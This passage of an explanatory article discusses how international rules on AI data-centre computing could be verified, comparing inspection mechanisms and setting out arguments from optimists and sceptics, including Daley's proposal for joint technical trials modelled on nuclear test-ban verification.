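| Quota of visits | Every request is an accusation | Logs covering the time between visits |
| Automatic trigger | An accuser must come forward and reveal what it knows | An acceptable rate of false alarms |
| Joint inspectors | The accused can call the report biased | Protection against spying |
| Yes-or-no tests | Inspectors might learn secrets | Equipment that both sides trust |
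| Penalty for refusal | The accused can keep inspectors out | A way to apply the penalty to a power with a veto |

Quotas and penalties need political agreement but no new technology, so governments could adopt them first. A quota of visits to count chips would be a sensible start. Inspectors would learn how many chips each side had and get practice working at each other's sites, though they would not learn what the chips had been used for.

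### The optimists and the sceptics

The optimists can point out that they assume difficult conditions. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that governments can split training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better methods will soon get more out of each chip, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. It still concludes that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Governments would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test each side's claims without revealing its secrets.

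Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors in the building can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. For example, they could check that the chips are connected to one another by slow cables. The chips could then still be used to answer users' questions, but a large training run would be impractical. No comparable change to a chemical plant would let it make pesticides but not weapons.

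The sceptics' best argument is that better technology might not produce an agreement. According to Daley, governments that fear espionage will restrict what inspectors see, which will leave doubts about compliance. Opponents at home will use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of espionage will grow. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless data. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race also has little reason to give its rival any warning.

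Daley nevertheless favours limited monitoring, and the optimists concede that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. The two sides differ mainly over whether governments would let inspectors use the technology once it exists. Daley suggests joint trials to find out what the equipment can detect and what sensitive information it leaks. His precedent is an international group of scientists that spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted many of their ideas. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, and that unofficial groups could begin them before governments agree on a treaty.
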